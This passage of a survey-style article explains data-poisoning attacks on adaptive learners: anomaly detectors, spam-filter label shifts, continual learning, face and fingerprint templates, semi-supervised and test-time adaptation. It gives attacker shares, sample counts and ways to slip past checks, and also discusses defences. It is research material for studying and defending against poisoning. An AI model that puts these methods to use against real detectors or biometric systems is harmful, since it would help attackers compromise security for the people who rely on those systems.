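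That figure covers many distributions of honest data, so the limit can restrict the attack more in a particular case. In the line example, the false-alarm rate reaches 1 per cent at a displacement of only 0.02, and the attack would end there. The guarantee requires the honest data to be symmetrical along the direction of the attack, because otherwise the honest points could themselves push the centre forward after a reset.

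Someone has to know which of the rejected points were honest, because ordinary break-in attempts also cause alarms. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured the false alarm rate on a trusted set of honest requests that they had set aside. For a working system, they suggest storing new data, for instance for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate before the detector learns from any of it. The operator still has to sort honest rejections from hostile ones. Kloft and Laskov also warn that if the limit on the false alarm rate is too low, learning will be switched off almost permanently, and if it is too high, an attack could go unnoticed.

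### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on real web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They used 2,950 normal requests and 20 kinds of exploit, inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

The first test gave the attacker full control over new data. The detector started with 250 normal requests and dropped the stored request most similar to each new one. The attacker had to overwrite about 5 to 88 requests, or 2 to 35 per cent of the starting number, to get the exploits accepted. The displacement grew linearly, at roughly half the rate of *i*/*n*. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower progress to the approximations needed to turn ideal attack points into actual requests.

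These exploits were easy targets, however. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training requests, they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At such distances, keeping all the old data would hardly have helped, as the first row of the earlier table shows. The experiment is therefore good evidence that poisoning works on real traffic, but weak evidence about how much harm forgetting old data does.

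The attacker share made more difference. Rearranging the ceiling formula gives the smallest share that can produce a displacement *D*, which is *D*/(1 + *D*). Kloft and Laskov calculated this for every exploit. Four of the 20 results show the range:

| Exploit | Distance outside the region, in radii | Attacker share needed |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin Overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
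| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

For 15 of the 20 exploits, the attacker would need between 13 and 15.2 per cent of all traffic. The report's summary gives a range of 5 to 20 per cent, but none of the calculated values reaches 20 per cent. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a shorter paper on the same experiments, gives the more accurate range of 5 to 15 per cent.

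Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks to check the calculated shares. The IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit got through when the attacker controlled 16 per cent of the traffic and failed at 14 per cent. In their 2012 article, they added a test with the exploit closest to the accepted region, which succeeded at 6 per cent and failed at 4.5 per cent. Both results fit the theory closely, although two exploits are a small sample.

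An attacker can supply 15 per cent of the traffic more easily on some sites than on others. Kloft and Laskov expect the cost to be exorbitant on a highly visible site, but if a server has a hundred visitors a day and each sends one request, 18 extra requests could be enough. Operators can make a large share harder to obtain by capping how much any one source contributes. Kloft and Laskov point out that limiting the attacker's share provides only passive protection, so they combine it with the false-alarm limit.

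### Bursts and drifting customers

The ceiling also assumes that every incoming point has the same chance of being hostile, regardless of what came before, but real attackers can choose when to send. Suppose a detector with a window of 1,000 receives 20,000 points a day, and the attacker sends all 1,000 of the day's hostile points in one uninterrupted run. The attacker share over the day is still 5 per cent, but the centre moves by a full radius, about 19 times the ceiling. A false-alarm limit would probably stop this if the operator measured the rate during the run. For the ceiling to hold, the attacker share has to stay low within every window, not just on average over the day. A slow attack at a fixed share moves this detector's centre less than a burst does, so any advantage it has would have to come from avoiding notice.

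The assumption about honest data is harder to defend. Kloft and Laskov assume that honest points always stay centred on the old mean, but detectors are usually retrained because honest data shift. Their experiments could not test this assumption because the simulations of attacks with a limited share drew normal requests at random from a fixed collection, which removed any trend over the ten days of recording.

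The balance of forces shows what is left of the guarantee if honest data drift. Suppose the honest mean moves to a displacement *m* in the attacker's direction and stays there. The centre now comes to rest where *D* = *v*(*D* + 1) + (1 − *v*)*m*, which gives

*D* = *m* + *v*/(1 − *v*).

As long as the detector keeps accepting the honest points, the attacker can hold the centre at most *v*/(1 − *v*) radii ahead of the honest data, even as those data drift. But the centre can now move any distance from its original position. An attacker with a 5 per cent share can shift the centre by only 0.053 radii, which is too little to reach a foreign point half a radius outside the region. If customers' behaviour drifts by 0.45 radii in the same direction, the attack succeeds, so waiting is worthwhile for an attacker who has reason to expect such a drift. Drift in the opposite direction makes the attack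 harder.

Drift also undermines the false-alarm limit. When honest data move faster than the centre can follow, the detector rejects more of them, even if nobody is attacking. When the false-alarm rate exceeds the limit, the centre returns to a position the honest data have already left, so the rate rises again. The operator would have to choose a new safe position, which requires knowing which recent data are honest.

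## Why accuracy can hold steady and then collapse

An owner who suspects someone is poisoning a classifier will probably check its accuracy first. Accuracy measures the share of samples that fall on the right side of the decision boundary, but not how far they are from it, so an attack can weaken a model for a long time while its answers stay correct. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) worked out when the answers of one simple kind of model change.

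### Labels that are only partly wrong

In this setting, a model learns from a stream of batches and uses each batch once. Its labels are numbers instead of class names. In a spam filter, the label could be positive for spam, negative for legitimate mail, and farther from zero in clearer cases. The attacker chooses a wrong function for the model to learn. Before each batch arrives, the attacker moves every label a fraction *a* of the way from its correct value toward the wrong function's value.

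The model is linear, so each score is a weighted sum of the features. If the correct and wrong functions are also linear, any mixture of the two is linear as well. The shifted labels are then exactly the scores of a linear model with the weights

correct weights + *a* × (wrong weights − correct weights).

A model that trains on these labels for long enough ends up with these weights, because they fit the labels perfectly.

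Suppose the attacker wants all answers reversed, so that the classifier labels spam as legitimate mail and legitimate mail as spam. The wrong weights are then the correct weights multiplied by −1, and the formula reduces to (1 − 2*a*) × the correct weights. The table shows the results for a message that should score +5.

| Label shift *a* | Weights, relative to the correct ones | Score of the message | Accuracy |
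|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | +5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | +4 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | +3 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | +2 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | +1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no answer |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 | 0% |

Each increase of 0.1 in the shift reduces the weights by the same amount. But the filter classifies using only the sign of the score, which stays correct until the shift reaches one half. At a shift of 0.4, the score has shrunk by four-fifths, while accuracy is unchanged. Monitoring the size of the scores would have revealed the decline from the start.

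Whole flips behave the same way if they affect both classes equally. If the attacker flips only spam labels, the errors build up more gradually.

### The price of a shift

Margiotta and colleagues don't fix the shift in advance. Their attacker wants the model to end up close to the wrong function but also wants to change the labels as little as possible, and a number *C* sets the price of changing them. For a constant shift, the model covers a fraction *a* of the distance to the wrong function, so 1 − *a* remains. The attacker therefore minimises

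(1 − *a*)² + *C**a*².

The minimum is at *a* = 1/(*C* + 1). Margiotta and colleagues proved that the best attack settles at this value even if the attacker can vary the shift over time, provided the batches are very large and only the long run matters. When *C* is 9, the attacker shifts labels by 0.1 and the filter stays accurate. When *C* is 1, the shift is 0.5, and for any lower *C* the filter reverses every answer. The paper's accuracy formula swaps the accurate and reversed cases, which contradicts the weights the paper derives.

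The break at *C* = 1 is of limited use to a defender, who can't observe the attacker's preferences. The shift is easier to estimate, since a company could ask trusted staff to re-score some incoming messages.

### When the attacker reaches only part of the data

If the attacker controls a share *v* of each batch, the average label shift across the batch is *v* × *a*. This average determines where the linear model settles, so its answers reverse only if *v* × *a* exceeds one half. The smaller the attacker's share, the further the attacker has to shift each label to reverse them.

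| Attacker share | Label shift needed to reach the break |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 10% | 5 |

A shift of 2 gives the message that should score +5 a label of −15. This is possible if labels can be any number, as with prices or sensor readings. If the only labels are "spam" and "legitimate", an attacker can shift a label by at most 1, which is a full flip. An attacker who controls less than half of the data then can't reach the point where accuracy collapses.

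This conclusion follows from the equations only if the attacker chooses samples independently of their features. Choosing them by their features changes the result considerably. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the correct scores follow a bell curve centred on zero. Flipping the 24 per cent of samples furthest from the boundary is then enough to reduce a linear model's weights to zero, because these samples have the most leverage. This agrees with the results of Xiao and colleagues for linear support vector machines.

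### Digits, cats and dogs

Margiotta and colleagues tested their predictions on two image tasks: telling handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For the digits, they used logistic regression and a small neural network. For the photographs, they took two larger networks already trained on a much bigger image collection and trained only the last layer of each.

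A separate network, trained on the real classes, supplied the correct labels as scores. The model under attack first learned from these labels until it stopped improving. The attacker then shifted all labels in each batch by the same amount, at most a full flip. Most results are averages over ten streams of 100,000 batches, but attacking the small neural network was so slow that each of its results comes from a single run.

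Accuracy collapsed in all four models once the attack was strong enough, so the abrupt failure isn't limited to linear models with artificial data. For logistic regression, the collapse happened near *C* = 1, when the model was about halfway between the correct and wrong functions. However, the attacker had to shift every label, and some models were more robust than others.

Batch size also affected the outcome. Margiotta and colleagues derived a formula for an attacker who looks only one training step ahead. With batches of *P* samples, the model moves on average

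1/(*CP*/(*P* + 2) + 1)

of the way to the wrong function. At a price of 1, this gives the following results.

| Batch size | Average label shift | Average distance moved toward the wrong function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the classifier learns from single samples, the attacker can move it three times as far with the same average change to the labels. This is because the attacker sees each sample before choosing the shift, and can concentrate the changes on the most influential samples. In a large batch, the same shift applies to every sample, so this advantage disappears. It returns in full if the attacker can shift each label in the batch separately.

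Small batches also make the collapse less sudden. The weights fluctuate from one batch to the next, so a model near the point of collapse is sometimes past it and sometimes not. Average accuracy therefore declines smoothly as attacks get stronger. Training on small batches may give the owner a little more warning from accuracy, but it also makes the model easier for an attacker to shift.

The attacker in all these tests could read the model's weights and see every clean batch, and faced no defences. Margiotta and colleagues note the lack of defences and their assumption that samples are independent, without the trends that real data streams have. They also studied only the state a model eventually settles into, but a real attacker may have a deadline.

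### Does going slowly make the attack stronger?

The equations for large batches also show what happens on the way to the final state. Let *m* be the fraction of the distance to the wrong function that the model has covered so far. Each batch closes a fixed fraction *k* of the gap between *m* and the current label shift:

new *m* = *m* + *k*(*a* − *m*).

In the experiments with artificial data, *k* was 0.02. With this value, we can compare an attacker who shifts labels by 0.6 from the first batch with one who raises the shift steadily from 0 to 0.6 over 1,000 batches and then keeps it there. Margiotta and colleagues did not make this comparison, so we infer the results below from their equations.

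| | Full shift at once | Slow increase |
|---|---|---|
| Batches until the answers reverse | 89 | 884 |
| Final position of the model | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Largest gap between label and model's own score, for the +5 message | 6 | 0.3 |

The slow attacker takes ten times as long and achieves the same result. This holds for any schedule, because *m* is a weighted average of past shifts and can't exceed the largest of them. An attacker who can't shift labels by more than 0.4 would never reverse an answer in this model. If the attacker stops at 0.6 and correct labels return, the filter's answers are right again within ten batches.

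The last row shows what the slow attacker gains. Suppose the company rejects any label that differs from the filter's score by more than 1. For the +5 message, the sudden attack starts with a label of −1 and fails immediately. In the slow attack, the filter's score falls along with the labels, so each new label is close to the current score. As with the centroid detector, slowness helps the attacker get past a check based on the current model. Without such a check, an attacker facing the linear model has no reason to be slow, except to keep people from noticing.

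Monitoring accuracy detects both attacks late, because accuracy stays at 100 per cent for 88 batches in one and 883 in the other, and then drops to zero.

### What earlier experiments found about timing

Most experiments from 2018 to 2021 on the timing of attacks against other models give little support to the idea that slow attacks are stronger.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), the attacker knew a stream of 400 samples in advance and could alter a limited number of them. The model was a form of logistic regression that learned from one sample at a time. If the attacker cared only about the final model, and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the two most effective attacks altered samples near the end of the stream. If the learning rate fell quickly, they altered samples at the start, because the first few samples then had the most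 influence. If the attacker wanted to do damage throughout the stream, the best attack was generally to alter a block of samples at the start and then reinforce the effect with evenly spaced changes, although on some data evenly spaced changes alone worked best.

The order of the samples therefore matters, but the best order depends on how fast the model learns and when the attacker needs the errors. In attacks that altered the samples' features, concentrating the changes often worked better than spreading them out. Wang and Chaudhuri also tried plain label flips at the start, at the end and at random positions, but they reported only the best of the three placements. It did worse than the best of the other attacks. Without separate results for each placement, their experiments don't show how much timing matters for label flips.

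*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studied an attacker who did not know the future data and had to plan with an estimate. In one test, a model tracked the centres of two groups of numbers, which were at −1 and +1. The attacker wanted to push the model's estimates to −3 and +3. Each attack received a total score that combined the distance from this goal with the size of the changes, so lower was better for the attacker. Doing nothing scored 3,643. An attacker who minimised only the immediate score made small changes at every step and did barely better, at 3,372. An attacker who planned ahead scored 1,265 by making large changes early and then small ones to hold the model in place. Results on ten real data sets followed the same pattern.

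This is evidence against slowness, but the scoring favoured speed. It penalised the attacker for every step the model spent away from the goal, and weighted early steps more heavily. An attacker who has plenty of time and mainly fears discovery would care less about speed. The result also seems to conflict with Margiotta and colleagues, whose short-sighted attacker did almost as well as one who knew the whole future. This is probably because they had tuned the short-sighted attacker to give the model's next state a very large weight, which partly makes up for not planning ahead.

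In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then prepared it for the attack over 1,000 updates while its accuracy stayed near 82 per cent. One further update on a harmless batch reduced accuracy to 28 per cent. Without the preparation, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83 to 72 per cent. Longer preparation made the collapse worse. In another test, accuracy after the harmless batch was 84 per cent with 50 steps of preparation, 63 per cent with 200 and 42 per cent with 500.

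The linear model can't behave like this, because a given batch of labels adds the same amount to *m* whatever happened before. A neural network's response to a batch depends on its current weights, so earlier updates can make it more sensitive to a later one. This is why a longer attack is stronger against a neural network. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a follow-up on detecting the attack, explains that the attack adapts to the model at each stage and spreads its effect over many stages, so that no single sample has to change conspicuously.

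However, the dramatic figures come from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the participants' model updates directly. When the attacker could only make faint changes to training images, the final batch lowered accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, even when every image had been changed during the preparation. When a tenth of the images had been changed, the drop was between 2 and 6 points. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy in general and did not aim to make it mistake one class for another. These results show that accuracy can stay steady while an attacker does serious preparation, but they do not show that slow label flips do more harm than fast ones.

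### When correct samples stop arriving

In all of these experiments, correct data of every kind kept arriving or could have kept arriving. In continual learning, by contrast, a model learns one task after another, and the data for a finished task usually don't come back. The main difficulty is keeping the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

*PACOL* shows how an attacker can exploit this. Liu and Ditzler trained models on five tasks in a row and then measured accuracy on each. In one series, each task was to recognise the ten handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The attacker waited until tasks 4 and 5, then added some mislabelled samples from task 1 to the training data. The model used generative replay, meaning it also trained on artificial imitations of earlier data to retain what it had learned.

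| Wrongly labelled samples in tasks 4 and 5 | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% | 94% |
| 5% | 17% | 88% | 94% |

An attacker share of 1 per cent almost halved accuracy on task 1, and an owner who tested only the newest task would have noticed nothing. This is consistent with the rule that wrong labels need a majority, because every real task 1 sample that arrived during tasks 4 and 5 had a wrong label. Only the imitations counteracted those labels, and they evidently weren't enough. In a similar series with pairs of digits, 5 per cent wrong labels reduced accuracy on the first pair from 87 to 4 per cent. That is far worse than guessing, so the model had learned wrong answers and not merely forgotten the right ones.

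The attack's effect varied with the dataset and the learning method. On photographs from CIFAR-10, 1 per cent of wrong labels lowered accuracy on the first task by less than 2 percentage points, and 3 per cent lowered it by about 6. One continual learner that uses no replay, and instead protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, lost 2 points at 1 per cent of wrong labels but 30 points at 5 per cent.

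Liu and Ditzler also developed an attack that leaves all labels correct and slightly alters the images of the later tasks. It did less damage but was much harder to spot. In one test, a filter that found 98 per cent of the flipped samples found only 8 per cent of the altered images.

Apart from any benefit of small steps, waiting helps an attacker in this situation because once a class stops appearing in the data, there are few correct labels to counteract a few wrong ones. The spam filter would be similarly vulnerable if one kind of spam disappeared for longer than the filter's four-week training window and the spammer then reintroduced it with the label "legitimate".

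More recent work has not settled how much timing matters. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes continual learners as more resistant to traditional poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with the results on rotated digits. It lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as future research. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) also calls poisoning in continual learning largely unexplored. It notes that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, and considers them unsuited to continual learning. An attacker who supplies the data for one task could poison most of what the model learns from at that time, even if the poisoned data is a small part of everything the model has seen.

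*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker by the number of tasks poisoned, the size of the change in each and the pattern of the changes. It proves that a model with a suitable check between tasks still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total. An attacker who poisons 10 of the first 100 tasks and 100 of the first 10,000 could meet that condition, since the poisoned share keeps shrinking. An attacker who poisons every hundredth task indefinitely does not meet it, however small each change is.

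## When the model supplies the wrong labels itself

A spammer who flips labels needs access to the people or accounts that supply them. When a system labels its own training data, the attacker only has to submit samples that the system will accept. The centroid detector worked this way, and so do some systems that recognise their owner's face.

### A chain of accepted samples

Suppose a face-recognition system reduces each photograph to a single number. The owner's face is at 0 and the attacker's is at 3. The system accepts any face within 1 of a stored centre, then moves the centre a fifth of the way toward that face.

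At first the system rejects the attacker. But a disguise that makes the attacker look more like the owner might put their face at 1, where the system accepts it and learns from it. This moves the centre to 0.2, so the next disguise can be slightly weaker.

| Attack sample | Position of the disguised face | Centre afterwards | Farthest face accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
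| 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

After ten samples, the system accepts the attacker without a disguise. Nobody entered a false label, and every face was within the limit when the system checked it.

A gap in the available samples stops this attack if it is wider than the acceptance radius. Suppose no disguise produces a face between 1.5 and 2.6. The attacker can bring the centre close to 1.5 by repeating the last usable disguise, but the system still rejects everything beyond 2.5. A narrower gap only delays the attack.

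The system could also apply a stricter threshold for learning than for access. If it accepts faces within 1 of the centre but learns only from those within 0.5, each attack sample moves the centre by 0.1, and the attacker needs 20 samples instead of ten. The stricter threshold alone doesn't break the chain, but a gap of just over 0.5 is now enough to break it.

The owner's logins pull the centre back. If the owner logs in after every attack sample, the centre never gets past 1, and the system never accepts the undisguised attacker. But if the attacker submits two samples for every login, the centre reaches 1.18 after eight attack samples. The system then rejects the owner and stops learning from the owner's face, so five more samples complete the attack. With the stricter learning threshold, the system stops learning from the owner's logins when the centre is at only 0.59. The owner is unlikely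 to notice, because the system still lets them in.

### Face templates that drift

A biometric system compares a face or fingerprint with a stored record called a template. Because faces age and lighting varies, some systems update the template with samples they have confidently matched to the owner. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) simulates an attack on this kind of updating.

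The matcher used principal component analysis, which describes each photograph by the few combinations of pixels that vary most across a collection of faces. The template was the average of ten photographs. The data covered 40 people, with 60 photographs of each. The researchers set the threshold for access so that about 1 per cent of impostors would get in, and the threshold for updates so that none would pass it. The attacker knew the template, the matching formula and both thresholds.

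The researchers tried all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. When each new sample had a fixed weight, the average chance that the system accepted the attacker's own face rose from about 1 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent after five attack samples. After ten, it was close to 50 per cent for most victims. Replacing the template completely usually took 10 to 20 samples. It took far more samples when the system kept all its old data, as the centroid formulas predict. Even then, the first few samples noticeably improved the attacker's chances.

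The strict update threshold did not prevent any of this, because an attacker who knew its exact value could stay just within it. Even without an attack, the threshold was so strict that the system never updated most people's templates from their own later photographs, so it blocked the genuine changes that updating was meant to follow.

The simulation gave the attacker an important advantage because the victims never logged in during the attack. The matcher was also poor, recognising several people less than half the time even before the attack.

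*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes a more realistic attacker who doesn't know the template but has a similar enough picture of the victim, perhaps from a social network. In results for one attacker-victim pair, with a template that averaged the latest five accepted images, the attack took about 14 samples, somewhat more than with perfect knowledge. The attacker already had a high chance of access halfway through. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) reports that such attacks could also succeed against other matchers and systems that store several templates per person.

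In the example by Roli and colleagues, the system also soon began to reject the victim. This could expose an attacker who wants secret access, but other attackers want the victim to be rejected. In *LOPA*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) gradually shifted fingerprint templates until the system refused the rightful users. Its average acceptance rate for genuine fingerprints fell by about 43 per cent.

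### Samples between two people

By 2019, neural networks had made face recognition much more accurate. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic tested whether an attacker could still get their own face into the victim's template through a series of samples between the two faces. They used three networks, each of which converts a photograph into hundreds or thousands of numbers, and compared three ways of matching those numbers.

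The attacker had one photograph of the victim and knew the network and the matching method, but not the stored template. The attacker could only present a face to the camera. The template started with ten photographs, and the system added every face it accepted and never discarded any. Lovisotto and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised photographs. The table gives the range across the three networks for 1,000 attacker-victim pairs.

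| What the system compares a new face with | Success after 1 sample | After 3 samples | After 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored photographs | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The nearest stored photograph | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A boundary drawn around the stored photographs | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Matching against the nearest photograph was by far the weakest method, and the one-dimensional example shows why. If the system stores a disguised face at 1, it accepts anything up to 2. If it then stores a face at 2, it accepts the attacker at 3. The attack takes two samples instead of ten, and the owner's logins can't undo it because the stored samples don't move.

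Averaging slowed the attack, but much less when the system gave recent samples more weight, which raised the success rate after three samples from 9–20 per cent to 55–86 per cent.

The system hardly ever began to reject the owner, because it kept all the old photographs. Kloft and Laskov proposed a false-alarm limit, which stops an attack when the detector starts rejecting honest samples. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that this limit would rarely have been triggered here. It also requires a separate collection of the owner's photographs, which such systems usually lack.

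Attackers who didn't know the network did much worse. When they prepared their samples on a different network, between 5 and 30 per cent of attacks succeeded after ten samples, compared with 77 to 100 per cent on the same network. Most failures occurred because the system never accepted the disguised faces, so the chain didn't start. Even these attackers had some help, because the researchers used the system under attack to tune the method for predicting which samples it would accept.

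All the experiments used photographs from a public collection, with the disguises added digitally, so they don't show how often a person standing in front of a real camera would succeed. Lovisotto and colleagues also did not attack a commercial product.

### Updates that all point the same way

As a countermeasure, Lovisotto and colleagues measured the direction of each accepted sample from the centre of the owner's photographs. Successive attack samples all lie roughly in the direction of the attacker's face. Genuine samples vary more in direction, so the system can reject consecutive updates whose directions are too similar.

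Honest changes can also have a consistent direction. A beard, for example, moves every photograph of its owner toward the same region. The researchers therefore tested more than 1.1 million honest updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. They set the detector so that the share of attack updates it missed equalled the share of honest updates it wrongly flagged. This error rate was 5 to 8 per cent overall, but 11 to 15 per cent for people wearing glasses or sunglasses.

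At this setting, when the system matched against the average, the detector caught over 99 per cent of attacks at the second sample. The system still accepted less than 6 per cent of the attacker's photographs at that point. When the system matched against the nearest photograph instead, 38 to 61 per cent of attacks had already succeeded after one sample, before the detector had a second direction to compare.

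A 5 to 8 per cent false-alarm rate may be acceptable if each false alarm only discards one update. But someone who has just grown a beard could lose many updates in a row, and the template would then not adapt to the change. A system could avoid this problem by asking for a PIN before it learns from a face, as Windows Hello did at the time, according to Lovisotto and colleagues. The PIN provides independent evidence that the label is right, though entering it is somewhat inconvenient for the owner.

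### One image in a large unlabelled collection

The same kind of chain can form within a single training run. In semi-supervised learning, a developer labels a few samples and collects many more without labels. The model predicts labels for the rest and trains on its confident predictions. As it learns, labels spread from the samples the developer labelled to similar ones, and from those to others.

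*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker can steer how labels spread. The attacker chooses an image for the model to misclassify and adds a series of unlabelled images that connect it to a correctly labelled image of the target class. The model correctly labels the image nearest the labelled one, learns from it, and gradually extends the label along the series. In one run, the model recognised the first image in the series after about ten passes through the data and misclassified the chosen image after about 80.

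Carlini tested the attack on three image collections, using the three training methods that were most accurate at the time. It succeeded in 67 per cent of trials when the added images made up 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data, and in 91 per cent when they made up 0.5 per cent. In a collection of 50,000 images, 0.1 per cent is 50 images. The attack didn't reduce the model's overall accuracy. Each combination of method, collection and share had only eight trials, so small differences between combinations mean little.

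These shares are far below the majority needed to flip a whole class because the attack aims to change the answer for only a single image. It therefore lacks the systematic class error that defines a gradual label-flipping attack, but it is still good evidence that a chain of self-assigned labels can carry a wrong label a long way.

Gaps between the added images broke the chain here too. A single added image near the boundary received its correct label. With some spacings, the wrong label spread about nine-tenths of the way along the chain and then stopped. At a share of 0.1 per cent, the attack succeeded in anywhere from none to seven of eight trials, depending only on the spacing.

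The attacker also needed to know at least one of the labelled training images. Without that knowledge, about half of the attacks succeeded at a share of 1 per cent. The other half still made the model misclassify the image, but not as the class the attacker wanted.

More accurate training methods were more vulnerable. The attack rarely worked against four older methods, which were only about 60 per cent accurate. Carlini suggests that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including the attacker's. More labelled images usually made the attack less successful. One method misclassified the chosen image in five of eight trials with 40 labelled images but in one of eight with 4,000. On the same dataset, though, the attack succeeded against the most accurate method in seven of eight trials with either number of labelled images.

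Carlini also proposed a defence that records how the model's answer for each unlabelled image changes during training. The answers for ordinary images depend on many neighbours, while those for the attacker's images depend mostly on each other. In the tests, this difference separated the two groups perfectly when the attack worked. When the attack failed, the defence still found all of the attacker's images but wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the ordinary ones. The defence requires the owner to train the model twice. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it.

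### When the same chain helps an honest learner

People still use self-labelling despite these risks because it can follow real change without anyone labelling the new data. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analysed a procedure that starts with a classifier trained on correct labels. When a batch of slightly different data arrives, the classifier labels it, and a new classifier trains on those labels. The new classifier then labels the next batch.

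In one experiment, a model learned to tell male from female students in American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98 per cent accurate on other portraits from those years but only 75 per cent accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-labelling the later portraits directly raised this to 77 per cent, while working through the intermediate years in order raised it to 84 per cent. With handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the gradual procedure reached 88 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when the model went directly to the most rotated digits.

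Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on the error under these conditions:

- **Small steps.** From one batch to the next, no sample in either class moves farther than the margin, the distance the classifier tries to keep between the samples and its boundary.
- **Separable classes.** In every batch, some straight boundary separates the two classes well, with that margin.
- **Constant proportions.** The share of each class stays the same.
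- **A good start.** The first classifier has a low error.

The proof also requires enough data in each batch, samples that aren't too extreme, and a training method that limits the influence of any single sample. Let *s* be the shift per step as a fraction of the margin. With unlimited unlabelled data, the error after *T* steps is at most

(2/(1 − *s*))^(*T* + 1) × the starting error.

The error here also counts samples on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it. If the starting error is zero, it stays at zero. Otherwise the limit on the error grows quickly. With a starting error of 1 per cent and steps of a tenth of the margin, the limit is 11 per cent after two steps and 54 per cent after four. After five it exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the error does grow exponentially. Under stronger assumptions, with two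 round bell-curve classes and unlimited data, they prove that a nearly optimal classifier can become and remain optimal as the classes move. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) improves the analysis of the same procedure.

After the first batch, the procedure receives no correct labels, so it can't distinguish a real shift in a class from one faked by an attacker's samples. An attacker who wants spam to pass as legitimate mail would try to make the legitimate class seem to drift toward the spam.

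Such an attacker can easily meet some of the conditions. They choose their own samples, so they can keep the steps small, and the company supplies the good starting classifier. The class proportions are a little harder to preserve, because every extra message the filter accepts adds to the legitimate class, but they change only slightly if the attacker sends only a small share of the messages.

The attacker's main obstacle is keeping legitimate mail and spam separable. Honest legitimate mail stays where it was, and ordinary spam keeps arriving. As the attacker's messages approach the spam, the two groups start to overlap, and no boundary can separate them with a clear margin. A face template has less protection because the system updates it only with samples it accepts as the owner's, so no photographs of other people hold the boundary in place. This may be one reason small numbers of samples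 were so effective against templates.

An attack may still succeed when a condition isn't met. The theory describes when an honest learner will succeed, and an attacker may benefit when the learner fails.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a shift in which each batch contained a larger share of fully rotated digits, rather than digits rotated slightly further. Gradual self-labelling then reached 33.5 per cent accuracy, no better than self-labelling directly on the fully rotated digits. Slowly increasing their share doesn't create a chain of small steps, because the digits at intermediate angles are still missing.

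### Models that adapt to every batch

Some models now learn from the inputs they classify, a practice called test-time adaptation. For example, a model trained on clear photographs might receive blurred or noisy ones and adjust some of its weights after each batch, commonly by reinforcing its own answers. If several users share the model, one user's inputs can affect the answers others receive.

Early studies found these models highly vulnerable, but Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that those studies assumed too much about what an attacker could know or do. In one earlier attack, the attacker could read the model's current weights and other users' inputs. In another, the attacker submitted all their samples before adaptation began. Su and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows only the original weights, which are often public, and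 who submits inputs during normal operation without seeing anyone else's.

Su and colleagues measured the error on other users' images, using a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and similar damage. The table compares the most harmful of five existing attacks, adapted where necessary to these rules, with the more harmful of their two new attacks.

| Adaptation method | Error without attack | Strongest existing attack | Strongest new attack |
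|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

TENT learns from every input. EATA and SAR skip inputs the model is unsure about, and CoTTA and ROID average the weights over many updates, so no single batch has much influence. Without adaptation, the model had an error of 43.8 per cent, so for SAR, CoTTA and ROID, switching adaptation off would have done more harm than any of these attacks.

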